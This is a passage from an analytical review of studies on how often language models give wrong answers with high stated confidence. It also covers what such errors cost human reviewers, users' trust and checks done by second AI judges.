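The 72% is a miss rate, not the chance that a confident answer is wrong. The other two rates can be calculated from the counts in the study's appendix. The models gave 659 answers at a confidence of 80 or above, and 120 of these were wrong, so the selective risk was 18%. The confident-error rate was 17%, because those 120 errors were out of 723 answers with a stated confidence.

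The miss rate is also misleading for comparing the two versions. In the easy version, 92 of 101 wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80, a miss rate of 91%, but the selective risk was 13%, lower than in the version with irrelevant documents. The irrelevant documents added 28 confident errors and 38 less confident ones, so a smaller share of the errors were confident, even though confident answers became less reliable.

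The six models also differ greatly at the top of the confidence scale. This table covers the hard version with the original grading. Each model's expected number of errors is calculated from its average confidence in the answers it rated 90 or above.

| Model | Answers at 90 or above | Wrong | Wrong expected | Miss rate at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 22 | 1.9 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 21 | 1.0 | 71% |
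| Muse Spark 1.2 | 101 | 22 | 2.6 | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 | 9 | 5.3 | 78% |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 | 7 | 5.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 | 5 | 4.6 | 47% |

The first three models made between 8 and 20 times as many errors as their confidence implied. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max were close to calibrated, and Claude Fable 5 was mildly overconfident. The miss rate does not show this difference, because it is the same for Muse Spark and Fable.

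The last three models were much less reliable when their confidence was just below 90. Of the 75 answers they gave with confidence between 80 and 89, 28 were wrong, while their confidence implied about 11 errors. A threshold of 80 would make these models look considerably worse than a threshold of 90 would.

These numbers all depend on an automatic grader that rejected many correct answers. It searched the model's answer for the expected text or number, so it could mark "$8.4M" wrong when the answer key had "$8.4 million", or a company's legal name wrong when the key had its stock ticker. For one question, the answer key required a detail the question didn't ask for, and only three of the six models ever supplied it.

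A provisional automated regrading reduced the share of wrong answers at 80 or above from 72% to about 50%. Sánchez checked 34 cases in which the regrading had overturned a "wrong" grade, without knowing which model had written each answer, and agreed with 30 of them. The regrading was slightly too lenient, but much more accurate than the original grades.

This correction matters even more for selective risk. The original grading left 47 wrong answers with confidence below 80. If the regrading only turned wrong answers into right ones, at most 47 of those remain. Since half of the remaining errors are at 80 or above, there are also at most about 47 confident errors, and the selective risk is at most about 7% instead of 18%. Even perfectly calibrated models would be expected to make about 35 errors in those 659 confident answers. The study is good evidence that flagship models make high-confidence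 errors, but after regrading it is weak evidence that the six models as a group are overconfident. The first three models in the table may well still be overconfident, since under the original grading they made 65 errors at 90 or above, and fewer than six were expected.

The errors also aren't independent, because they come from only 41 questions and the models tended to fail on the same ones. Among the questions that at least one model failed on, the share that at least four of the six failed on was 47% under the original grading and 14% after regrading.

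### One model on different tasks

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) avoided most grading problems by using a task that a program can check. It gave 24 models 200 proofs made of equations, with some steps missing from each proof, and asked the models to fill the gap or report that nothing could fill it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers had first asked for a number between 0 and 1, but the models used only a handful of values.

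Calibration gaps were computed by treating the five confidence levels as probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. For almost all models, the largest calibration gap was at level 4 or 5 and came from overconfidence. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrongly declared more than 150 gaps impossible to fill, with a median confidence of 4. Their explanations often cited the complexity of the problem, which is a reason to be less confident.

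GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the exceptions, with gaps at level 5 of only 0.008 and 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 0.12 there. The paper doesn't report selective risk, but these gaps imply it. Between 4% and 6% of GPT-5.2's answers at level 5 were wrong, and about 17% of Gemini's. (Gemini's gap can't come from underconfidence, because that would require an accuracy of 107%.)

GPT-5.2's result depends partly on treating level 5 as 0.95, although the prompt described that level as perfect confidence. If level 5 meant 0.99, the gap would be between 0.03 and 0.05, and the model would have made four to six times as many errors as expected.

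The maximum calibration error is again a poor measure of calibration in the confidence tail. It was 0.5 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, far above their gaps at level 5. A single answer at a lower level could produce either value.

The good results at level 5 did not carry over to forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated overall, but only 14 of its 20 predictions at 90% confidence or above were right. A calibrated model with the same average confidence (94.6%) would make six or more errors in 20 predictions about once in 2,000 tries, so the overconfidence is very likely real, although the 95% interval for the error rate is wide (12% to 54%).

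GPT-5.2, run at its highest reasoning effort, did much worse. Its average confidence at 90% or above exceeded its accuracy by 62 percentage points, so between 62% and 72% of those predictions were wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar gap of 63 points. (The paper also states that models are wrong 15% to 32% of the time at this confidence, which its own figures contradict for every model except Claude.)

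GPT-5.2 was nearly calibrated at high confidence on proofs but badly overconfident on forecasts. This is probably because a model can check a proof step by step before rating it but can't check whether an event will happen. A low error rate at high confidence on one task is poor evidence of a low rate on another.

Some models are underconfident instead. The multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench* cover spatial reasoning, calculation, exact wording in books, and facts that a model cannot know. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and wording questions, and nearly all of its confidences were either close to 25%, the chance of guessing right, or between 80% and 100%.

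*ConfidenceBench* mainly uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about what a model would score if it were completely certain of every answer and wrong 37% of the time. The Brier score mixes accuracy and calibration across all confidence levels, so it can't replace an error rate for answers above a high confidence threshold, which *ConfidenceBench* doesn't report.

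### When the right answer is missing or rare

A careful model should become less confident when it is less likely to be right. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models do this, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first asked the models the original questions, then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so that every other choice was wrong.

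The paper's main safety measure is the confident-error rate at a stated confidence of 0.8. The miss rates in this table follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Model | Confident-error rate, original questions | Miss rate, original questions | Confident-error rate, right option removed | ECE, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.4% | 20% | 18.6% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 83% | 42.8% | 0.49 |
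| GPT-4o mini | 24.8% | 84% | 42.4% | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 22.2% | 89% | 82.8% | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 99% | 76.0% | 0.76 |

(The paper's figures for LLaMA-3 conflict, since another column puts its share of wrong answers at 79.8%, below its share of confidently wrong ones.)

Removing the correct option had little effect on the confidence of four of the models, but GPT-5's average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69. Tahermazandarani and colleagues' conclusion that confidence is largely insensitive to the missing information therefore applies to those four but not to GPT-5. GPT-5 abstained on 19% of the altered questions, half as often as GPT-4o, but it made fewer than half as many confident errors because it stated lower confidence in its wrong answers. GPT-4o still has the better ECE, because ECE also counts GPT-5's errors at moderate confidence, which a user who checks every answer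 below 0.8 confidence would review anyway.

The test is less realistic than its description suggests, because the questions keep all the clinical details and leave out only the correct option. A model that knows the answer could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false and pick the closest remaining option. The results show how models behave when no option is correct, which is easier to set up in an experiment than a patient history with missing facts.

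Rare diseases are a more natural test. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the recorded symptoms of 2,000 real patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses, each with a stated confidence. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, put the right disease first for 40.6% of patients with less rare conditions but only 4.3% of those with ultra-rare ones. Its ECE was 0.42 for the first group and 0.73 for the second.

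Most of that rise comes from the fall in accuracy. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. That puts its average confidence at roughly 0.8 in both groups, even though its diagnoses in one group were about a tenth as likely to be right as in the other.

Its confidence still separated right diagnoses from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.90 on ultra-rare diseases. But good ranking can't make up for a shortage of right answers. If a model is right in a share p of all cases and a user accepts a share c of them, the accuracy of the accepted answers is at most

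min(1, p/c).

With accuracy p = 4.3% and coverage c = 10%, at least 57% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong, even if the ranking is perfect. Recalibrating or changing the threshold can't lower that minimum at the same coverage, because there aren't enough right answers to accept.

Jiang and colleagues let four small models select cases by their own stated confidence, and 82% to 98% of the selected diagnoses were wrong, a measure called selective risk. The selection was crude because many cases tied on confidence. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same top confidence to 92% of its cases, so a threshold could hardly separate them.

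### Errors on facts that a model knows

Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. To find such errors, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, asked a model each trivia question six times and kept those it answered correctly every time. They then asked those questions again with an unusual introduction. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, a student was trying his best on a hard test that he only needed to pass, and the text contained deliberate spelling mistakes.

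These introductions made the models get some of the known answers wrong. The researchers measured confidence in each error in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens, and the spread of meanings among repeated answers. With the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as confident.

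This is a miss rate that covers only errors on known facts. It can't show how often confident answers are wrong or whether the models are overconfident. Mistral 7B's best threshold was only 0.5, and even a calibrated model could be wrong almost half the time at that level. The instruction-tuned version provides stronger evidence, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

The confident errors were also fairly repeatable. For Mistral 7B on the question set TriviaQA, those made under the two introductions overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for same-sized random samples of errors. Random sampling noise would not produce this overlap. Simhi and colleagues also removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors because they might have been correct answers worded differently, so bad grading is an unlikely explanation.

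The study tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on prompts chosen because they cause errors, so the 10% to 40% range doesn't apply to ordinary use of current flagship models. The study does show that a system that declines to answer when confidence is low will not catch these errors, even though the model could have answered correctly with a plainer prompt.

### Fewer confident errors, or less confidence?

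A model can make fewer confident errors simply by stating lower confidence in everything. Suppose a new prompt lowers every confidence in the running example by 0.06. For a user with a threshold of 0.9, this has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.99. The user then accepts only group D, so the confident-error rate falls from 1.3% to 0.4% while selective risk rises from 6.5% to 20%.

If the prompt instead lowered only group D's confidence, from 0.99 to 0.80, the confident-error rate would fall less, to 0.9%. But selective risk would also fall, to 5%, and the user would still accept 1,800 answers. A fair test of a remedy therefore compares selective risk at the same coverage with and without it, which few studies do.

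**Warnings in the prompt.** Tahermazandarani and colleagues added notes to their original medical questions. The strongest note warned that the information might be insufficient and asked the model to answer cautiously. The confident-error rate fell from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o mini and from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o, two of the five models tested, but hardly changed for LLaMA-3 or Mistral. The researchers nevertheless conclude that such warnings don't meaningfully help.

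For GPT-4o mini, this was probably a general drop in confidence, since its average confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.86 while its accuracy also fell slightly, from 70.6% to 68.2%. When a model uses only a few confidence values, a small shift can move many answers across a fixed threshold. The result may also depend on whether answers at exactly 0.8 count, because the paper's formula includes them but its text describes only those above 0.8.

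*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models are less confident that an answer is right when it appears in the user's message than when it appears in their own earlier reply. Across six open models tested on MMLU, average confidence was lower for answers in the user's message by 16 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

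The remedy is to move the answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence. This needs no training, and it lowered average ECE on MMLU by between 0.10 and 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. But they measured ECE, the Brier score and average confidence, not errors above a threshold. Confidence also fell for right and wrong answers alike, and any general reduction in confidence improves the ECE of an overconfident model. The clearest benefit was in a cluster of wrong answers whose confidence fell from as much as 0.6 to almost zero, but a user with a threshold of 0.8 would have rejected those answers anyway.

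The setup also makes the answers seem more like the model's own than they were. On MMLU, the researchers put each of the four options in the model's reply in turn, including those it would never have chosen. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The effect also appeared, though it was mostly smaller, on school mathematics, common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without answer options.

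The chat format is only a minor cause of miscalibration in these models. In a separate comparison based on token probabilities, training base models to be assistants raised average ECE by 13 percentage points, and the chat format added less than 3.

In results from January 2026, training a model with 8 billion parameters to avoid confident mistakes, by penalizing them, cut the share of wrong predictions above a confidence of 0.5 from 24.4% to 15.3%. The drop alone doesn't show whether the model became better at judging when it was right or just less confident overall. A confidence of 0.5 is also far below the level at which most users would accept an answer unchecked. An advantage of He and colleagues' work on training with stated confidence targets is that the results include how often the model abstains.

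**Using a more accurate model can reduce high-confidence errors.** The rare-disease study allows the fairest comparison, because it holds coverage at 10%. On ultra-rare cases, selective risk (the error rate among the cases in which a model was most confident) was about 75% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and about 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, with reasoning switched on. Both figures assume that ties in confidence are broken in the model's favour. Because coverage was the same, a general reduction in confidence can't explain the improvement. DeepSeek was right in 22% of all ultra-rare cases, compared with 4.3% for Qwen, which raised the maximum accuracy that any confidence threshold could achieve at this coverage.

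Jiang and colleagues also replaced the language model with a program that compares a patient's symptoms with published disease profiles. They measured confidence by the difference in score between the program's two highest-ranked diseases. In the 10% of cases with the largest difference, the program was right 74% to 81% of the time, about as often as with DeepSeek. But one curator had created almost all the patient records and written many of the disease profiles. When the researchers removed every detail that a patient's own source publication supported, accuracy in the selected cases fell to 12.3%. This probably removed genuine evidence too, so the true accuracy is uncertain.

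The same kind of score also helped Exomiser, a tool that clinicians already use. Exomiser was right in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases overall and in 29.0% of the tenth with the largest score gap between its top two candidates, so 71% of the answers accepted this way were still wrong. Its own top score was useless for selecting cases because too many of them tied.

### What the results support together

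The studies report different rates, and only some provide enough information to calculate selective risk.

| Source and task | Confidence | Threshold | Rate reported | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkoudas and Batzoglou, proofs | Stated, five levels | Level 5 | None (calibration gap) | GPT-5.2: 4–6%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 17% |
| Sánchez, financial documents | Stated, 0–100 | 80 | Miss rate | Six models: 18%, or about 7% at most after regrading |
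| *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, forecasts | Stated | 90% | Selective risk, as accuracy | Claude Opus 4.5: 30%; GPT-5.2: 62–72% |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues, original medical questions | Stated, 0–1 | 0.8 | Confident-error rate | Mistral 7B: 50–53%; others unknown |
| Jiang and colleagues, ultra-rare diseases | Stated | Each model's top group | Selective risk, as accuracy | Four small models: 82–98% |
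| Simhi and colleagues, known trivia | Token probabilities and repeated answers | Fitted to the data | Miss rate | Unknown |

(Mistral's selective risk follows from its average confidence of 0.987, which leaves room for at most 6.5% of its answers below 0.8.)

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because even for one model on one set of questions, the source of confidence can change the result greatly. On the medical questions without a right option, LLaMA-3's stated confidence averaged 0.97, while its token probabilities averaged 0.28. Accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would keep almost all of them by the first measure and at most about a third by the second.

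The best-supported conclusion is that models lower their confidence too little when questions become harder or impossible to answer. This happened with ultra-rare diseases and with questions missing the right option, and it would also explain the poor forecasts. The effect varies by model, since GPT-5 lowered its confidence noticeably when the right option was missing and Mistral 7B did not.

Overconfidence at the highest confidence levels is common but not universal. GPT-5.2 was close to calibrated on proofs, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max were close to calibrated on financial documents, even before regrading. Most of the extreme figures come from small or older models, or from tasks designed to be difficult, so they are poor estimates of how often a current flagship model is confidently wrong in everyday use.

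There is less evidence on what reduces confident errors. Changing the prompt can reduce their number at a fixed threshold, but no study here shows that it makes the remaining confident answers more reliable. Using a more accurate model did make confident diagnoses of ultra-rare diseases more reliable, though about a fifth of the model's most confident diagnoses were still wrong.

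## What confident errors cost those who rely on the answers

Confident errors matter more than other errors if people check only the answers a model gives with low confidence and act on the rest. People might do this because they don't have time to check every answer. Errors above their confidence threshold then go unnoticed, and do more harm than errors that somebody corrects.

In the running example, a reviewer with a threshold of 0.9 reads the 8,000 answers in groups A and B and can catch 2,800 errors. The other 2,000 answers, 130 of them wrong, go straight to the user. If the threshold rises to 0.99, the reviewer also reads the 1,800 answers in group C. Only group D's 40 errors then reach the user, but they make up one in five of the 200 unchecked answers.

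The extra reading finds few errors. The reviewer finds an error in about one in three answers in groups A and B, but only one in twenty in group C. Group D, which nobody reads, has an error in one in five. A reviewer with time for 8,200 answers who follows the confidence scores will spend the last 200 checks on group C and find about 10 errors. The reviewer would have found 40 by spending those checks on group D, so the model's overconfidence leads to 30 fewer errors being found. It makes no difference to a reviewer with time for only 8,000 answers, because groups A and B are still the best places to look.

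### How scarce and how reliable checking is

Much of the evidence on checking comes from doctors who edit AI-written drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers compared AI drafts with real replies and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

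Automatic drafts can also create unnecessary work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (*NPJ Digital Medicine*, 2025) followed 75 health workers in New York City, who used about 19% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, which gave staff more to read.

*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites simulations in which editing one draft took an average of 4.5 minutes. At that speed, checking groups A and B would take 600 hours. Checking group C would take another 135 hours, or an hour and a half for each error found. Short factual answers are usually quicker to check than clinical notes, but the assumption that checking time is limited seems safe.

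People who check AI answers may still miss the errors. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The medical information service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. The study was small, and other reviewers have done better. *For the record* cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

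If the reviewer in the running example missed even 12% of the 2,800 errors in groups A and B, they would overlook about 340, more than twice the 130 that pass unread. The unread errors would outnumber the overlooked ones only if the reviewer missed fewer than 4.6% of the errors in the answers they read. For a model like this one, better checking could therefore prevent more errors than better confidence scores.

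That objection weakens when more of a model's errors are confident. If a share m of all errors lies above the threshold and the reviewer misses a share r of the rest, the unread errors outnumber the overlooked ones when

m > r × (1 − m).

In the running example m is only 4.4%, but in Sánchez's test of six flagship models on financial documents, about half of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or above, even after regrading. When m is one half, more errors go unread than are read and overlooked, as long as the reviewer catches any at all.

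### Whether confidence decides what people check

People rely more on answers that sound certain, but they don't apply a strict cutoff. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual speakers hard geography questions, showed them only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and had them choose whether to rely on that answer or look it up themselves. Participants relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

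In a separate test on MMLU questions, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. Rathi and colleagues multiply the error rate by the reliance rate to estimate how often someone would rely on a wrong answer of this kind, and get 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people trust right and wrong answers equally and combines results from different questions. In the experiment, people looked up about a third of even the most certain answers. If users in the running example did the same, they would find about 45 of the 130 errors.

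Showing people a model's uncertainty doesn't always lead them to check the right things. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a language model's uncertainty to people making decisions. Uncertainty scores on individual words made participants agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at detecting errors. Scores on the relations stated in an answer made participants click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

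In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how miscalibrated confidence affects decisions by asking 126 people to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants did 10 practice tasks and 30 real ones without learning which answers were right.

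| AI's average confidence | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Misuse means following wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting right advice. The misuse and disuse rates can't be simple shares of the wrong and right advice, because the middle group adopted 57% of the advice overall. The gain in accuracy is easier to interpret than these rates. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident.

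In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback during the practice tasks. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and their misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%. But their disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%, and their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, which was not significantly more than without the warning. Participants had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence scores.

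The experiments support the claim that people follow confidence scores even when the scores are misleading. They provide less evidence about the confidence tail, because the scores were 10 points too high for every answer.

The same results are also a reason not to put confident errors first, since underconfidence reduced the benefit of the AI's advice about as much as overconfidence did. In this task, a wrong answer did the same harm whether it came from trusting the AI too much or too little. Where a reviewer can check answers, underconfidence mostly wastes the reviewer's time. If the model in the running example gave group C a confidence of 0.89, a reviewer with a threshold of 0.9 would have to read 1,800 more answers and would catch 90 errors in them. The extra reading would be worthwhile only if missing one error were worse than spending the time to check 20 answers.

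### Whether users can learn to correct for overconfidence

Overconfidence would matter less if people learned to discount it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people do this by asking 200 participants to predict whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common in an animation. The colours were equally common, so participants could judge only by the AI's confidence. After each round, they found out whether they had predicted correctly.

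People with an overconfident AI predicted correctly 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% of the time in the last ten. The share of the AI's wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. A group whose AI had undistorted confidence predicted correctly 86% of the time by the end, so overconfidence left no lasting disadvantage.

This is good evidence that people can correct for a steady bias when they get immediate feedback. Users of the running example would have much less to learn from. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, but a user who sees 50 answers from the running example has only an 18% chance of seeing any of group D's errors. Users who accept confident answers without checking them may never find out that some were wrong.

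Group D is also harder to learn about because its answers have higher confidence but lower accuracy than group C's. When Li and Steyvers reversed the AI's confidence completely, so that high confidence signalled a wrong answer, participants reached only 69%, and 44% of them had not learned the pattern by the end.

A reviewer can create the missing feedback by checking a few randomly chosen confident answers. Twenty checks in group D would usually reveal the overconfidence there, and would add little work to the 8,000 other checks.

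### What confident errors do to trust

Confident errors can also do harm when users notice them. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an answer and a confidence level from a simulated AI. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth.

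For the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time and its confidence was a good guide throughout. Another group saw 10 such questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. After the five errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

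A follow-up experiment varied the number of confident errors. One had no clear effect on bets, but three lowered them. After question 40, people who had seen five could again judge when the AI was right almost as well as the control group (90% correct compared with 92%), but they still bet less (5.3 cents compared with 6.8).

The loss of trust also spread from one type of question to another. When the confident errors were all on either trivia or mathematics, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other.

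These effects may differ in size with real models. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary questions calibrated, but the AI's right answers had confidences of 45% to 85% and its wrong ones 20% to 55%. Every answer above 55% was therefore right until the AI made five confident errors in a row. Users of a real model would normally see confident errors from the start, and further apart.

Correct answers given with low confidence reduced earnings almost as much as confident errors did. People who saw five of them in a row, with confidences of 10% to 40%, went on to earn 4.2 cents per question, although their bets fell less than after confident errors. This again suggests that underconfidence also deserves attention.

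The experiment adds loss of trust to the harms covered by the argument from selective review. Errors that a reviewer misses can't reduce trust until someone discovers them. Users may then start rejecting good answers, including answers on other subjects.

### Using a second model as the check

If there aren't enough people to check the confident answers, another AI model could check them. This works only if the second model is right where the first is wrong, and recent studies of AI judges suggest it often isn't.

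*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares five AI judges that grade texts such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. Two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted grade and write no text. The other three are fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of texts and checked how the language models had graded the same cases.

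| Decision model | Verdicts that repeat its confident error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The expected rate is already high because judges share general habits, such as grading more harshly than people do. The researchers estimated it from how often each language model gave the same wrong grade in other cases with the same criterion and human grade. More expensive models from the three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

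If a second model repeated group D's errors at these rates, it would disagree with only one or two of the 40 in Jev's case and about five in the Decider's, compared with about 20 at the expected rate.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable grades. Where several people had graded the same text, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Answers to factual questions leave less room for disagreement, so the rates could be lower there. The rates also varied between data sets. On a set of health conversations outside the main sample, the language models repeated 44% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 25%.

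Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a common way to combine models, in which a cheap model keeps its confident verdicts and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive model. With the fast language models as the second stage, the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen to fit the results. On most data sets it matched the best language model at less than half the cost, but it leaves the first model's confident errors in place.

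Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another to nine models from seven model families. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The correction for repeated answers to the same question applies here too, and the nine judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes.

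All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would all be wrong on fewer than one. The nine gave the same verdict on 319 questions, and 9% of those verdicts were wrong. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which human annotators disagree, but differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

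Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a confident answer is right. A better check uses something the models don't share, such as a source document, a calculation or a person who knows the subject. Sánchez proposes that every claim come with a "receipt", a link to the specific evidence behind it, so that the person who signs a financial report and bears the consequences can check it before signing. Sánchez doesn't test how many errors this would catch.

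### Calibration, ranking and cost

Better calibration alone would leave most of the errors that bypass the reviewer. At a threshold of 0.9, 130 errors go unreviewed, compared with the 92 expected from the model's confidences. Lowering group D's confidence to 0.80 would send its answers to the reviewer, who could then catch all 40 of its errors. Group C's 90 errors would still go unreviewed, because that group is already calibrated.

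Some researchers consider exact probabilities less important than a model's ability to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue for measuring this ability because high confidence can raise people's trust even when the AI is inaccurate. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show mathematically that a less accurate AI can be more helpful if it is better at this. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer only when it is more likely to be right than the person's own.

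Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time consults an AI that is also right 70% of the time. If the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.9, one formula puts their combined accuracy at 83%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.6, the combined accuracy is only 80%. An experiment with 110 people confirmed that people make better decisions when the AI's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

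The formula assumes that the person knows how accurate the AI is at each confidence level, but overconfidence makes the AI seem more accurate than it is. It also assumes that accuracy always rises with confidence, so it doesn't allow for a group like D. Such a group can exist even when the overall ranking is good. The running example has an AUROC of 0.686, and moving group D to its correct place between groups B and C would raise it only to 0.689, because the group is so small.

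Another objection is that nobody would need a tail metric if all the costs were known. The user could add the cost of checking to the cost of errors for each policy and choose the one with the lowest total. The table gives these totals for the running example, counting each check as one unit and assuming that the reviewer catches every error in the answers checked.

| Groups checked | Checks | Errors that pass | Total cost if an error costs 10 | Total cost if an error costs 100 |
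|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,930 | 29,300 | 293,000 |
| A and B | 8,000 | 130 | 9,300 | 21,000 |
| A, B and D | 8,200 | 90 | 9,100 | 17,200 |
| A, B and C | 9,800 | 40 | 10,200 | 13,800 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If avoiding an error is worth 10 checks, a user who trusts the confidence scores will check groups A and B. The checks and the remaining errors are together equivalent to 9,300 checks, and knowing about group D would reduce this total by only 2%. If avoiding an error is worth 100 checks, the same user will check every answer with confidence below 0.99 and expect two errors among the 200 left unchecked. There are 40, which brings the total to 13,800, compared with 10,000 for checking everything.

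The objection is right that total harm is what matters in the end, but the user can't calculate it without knowing how often group D is wrong, which a tail metric is meant to measure. The harm from an error also differs between users, so a developer who publishes error rates at several thresholds lets each user calculate their own total.

Confident errors therefore deserve priority when the harm from a mistake far outweighs the effort of a check, when people accept confident answers without reading them, and when reviewers catch most of the errors in the answers they read. This argument for priority fails if people also act on doubtful answers that nobody has checked. With time for only 4,000 checks, the reviewer in the running example would cover group A and let group B's 1,000 errors through. The 130 confident errors would then be only 12% of the errors that reach the user.
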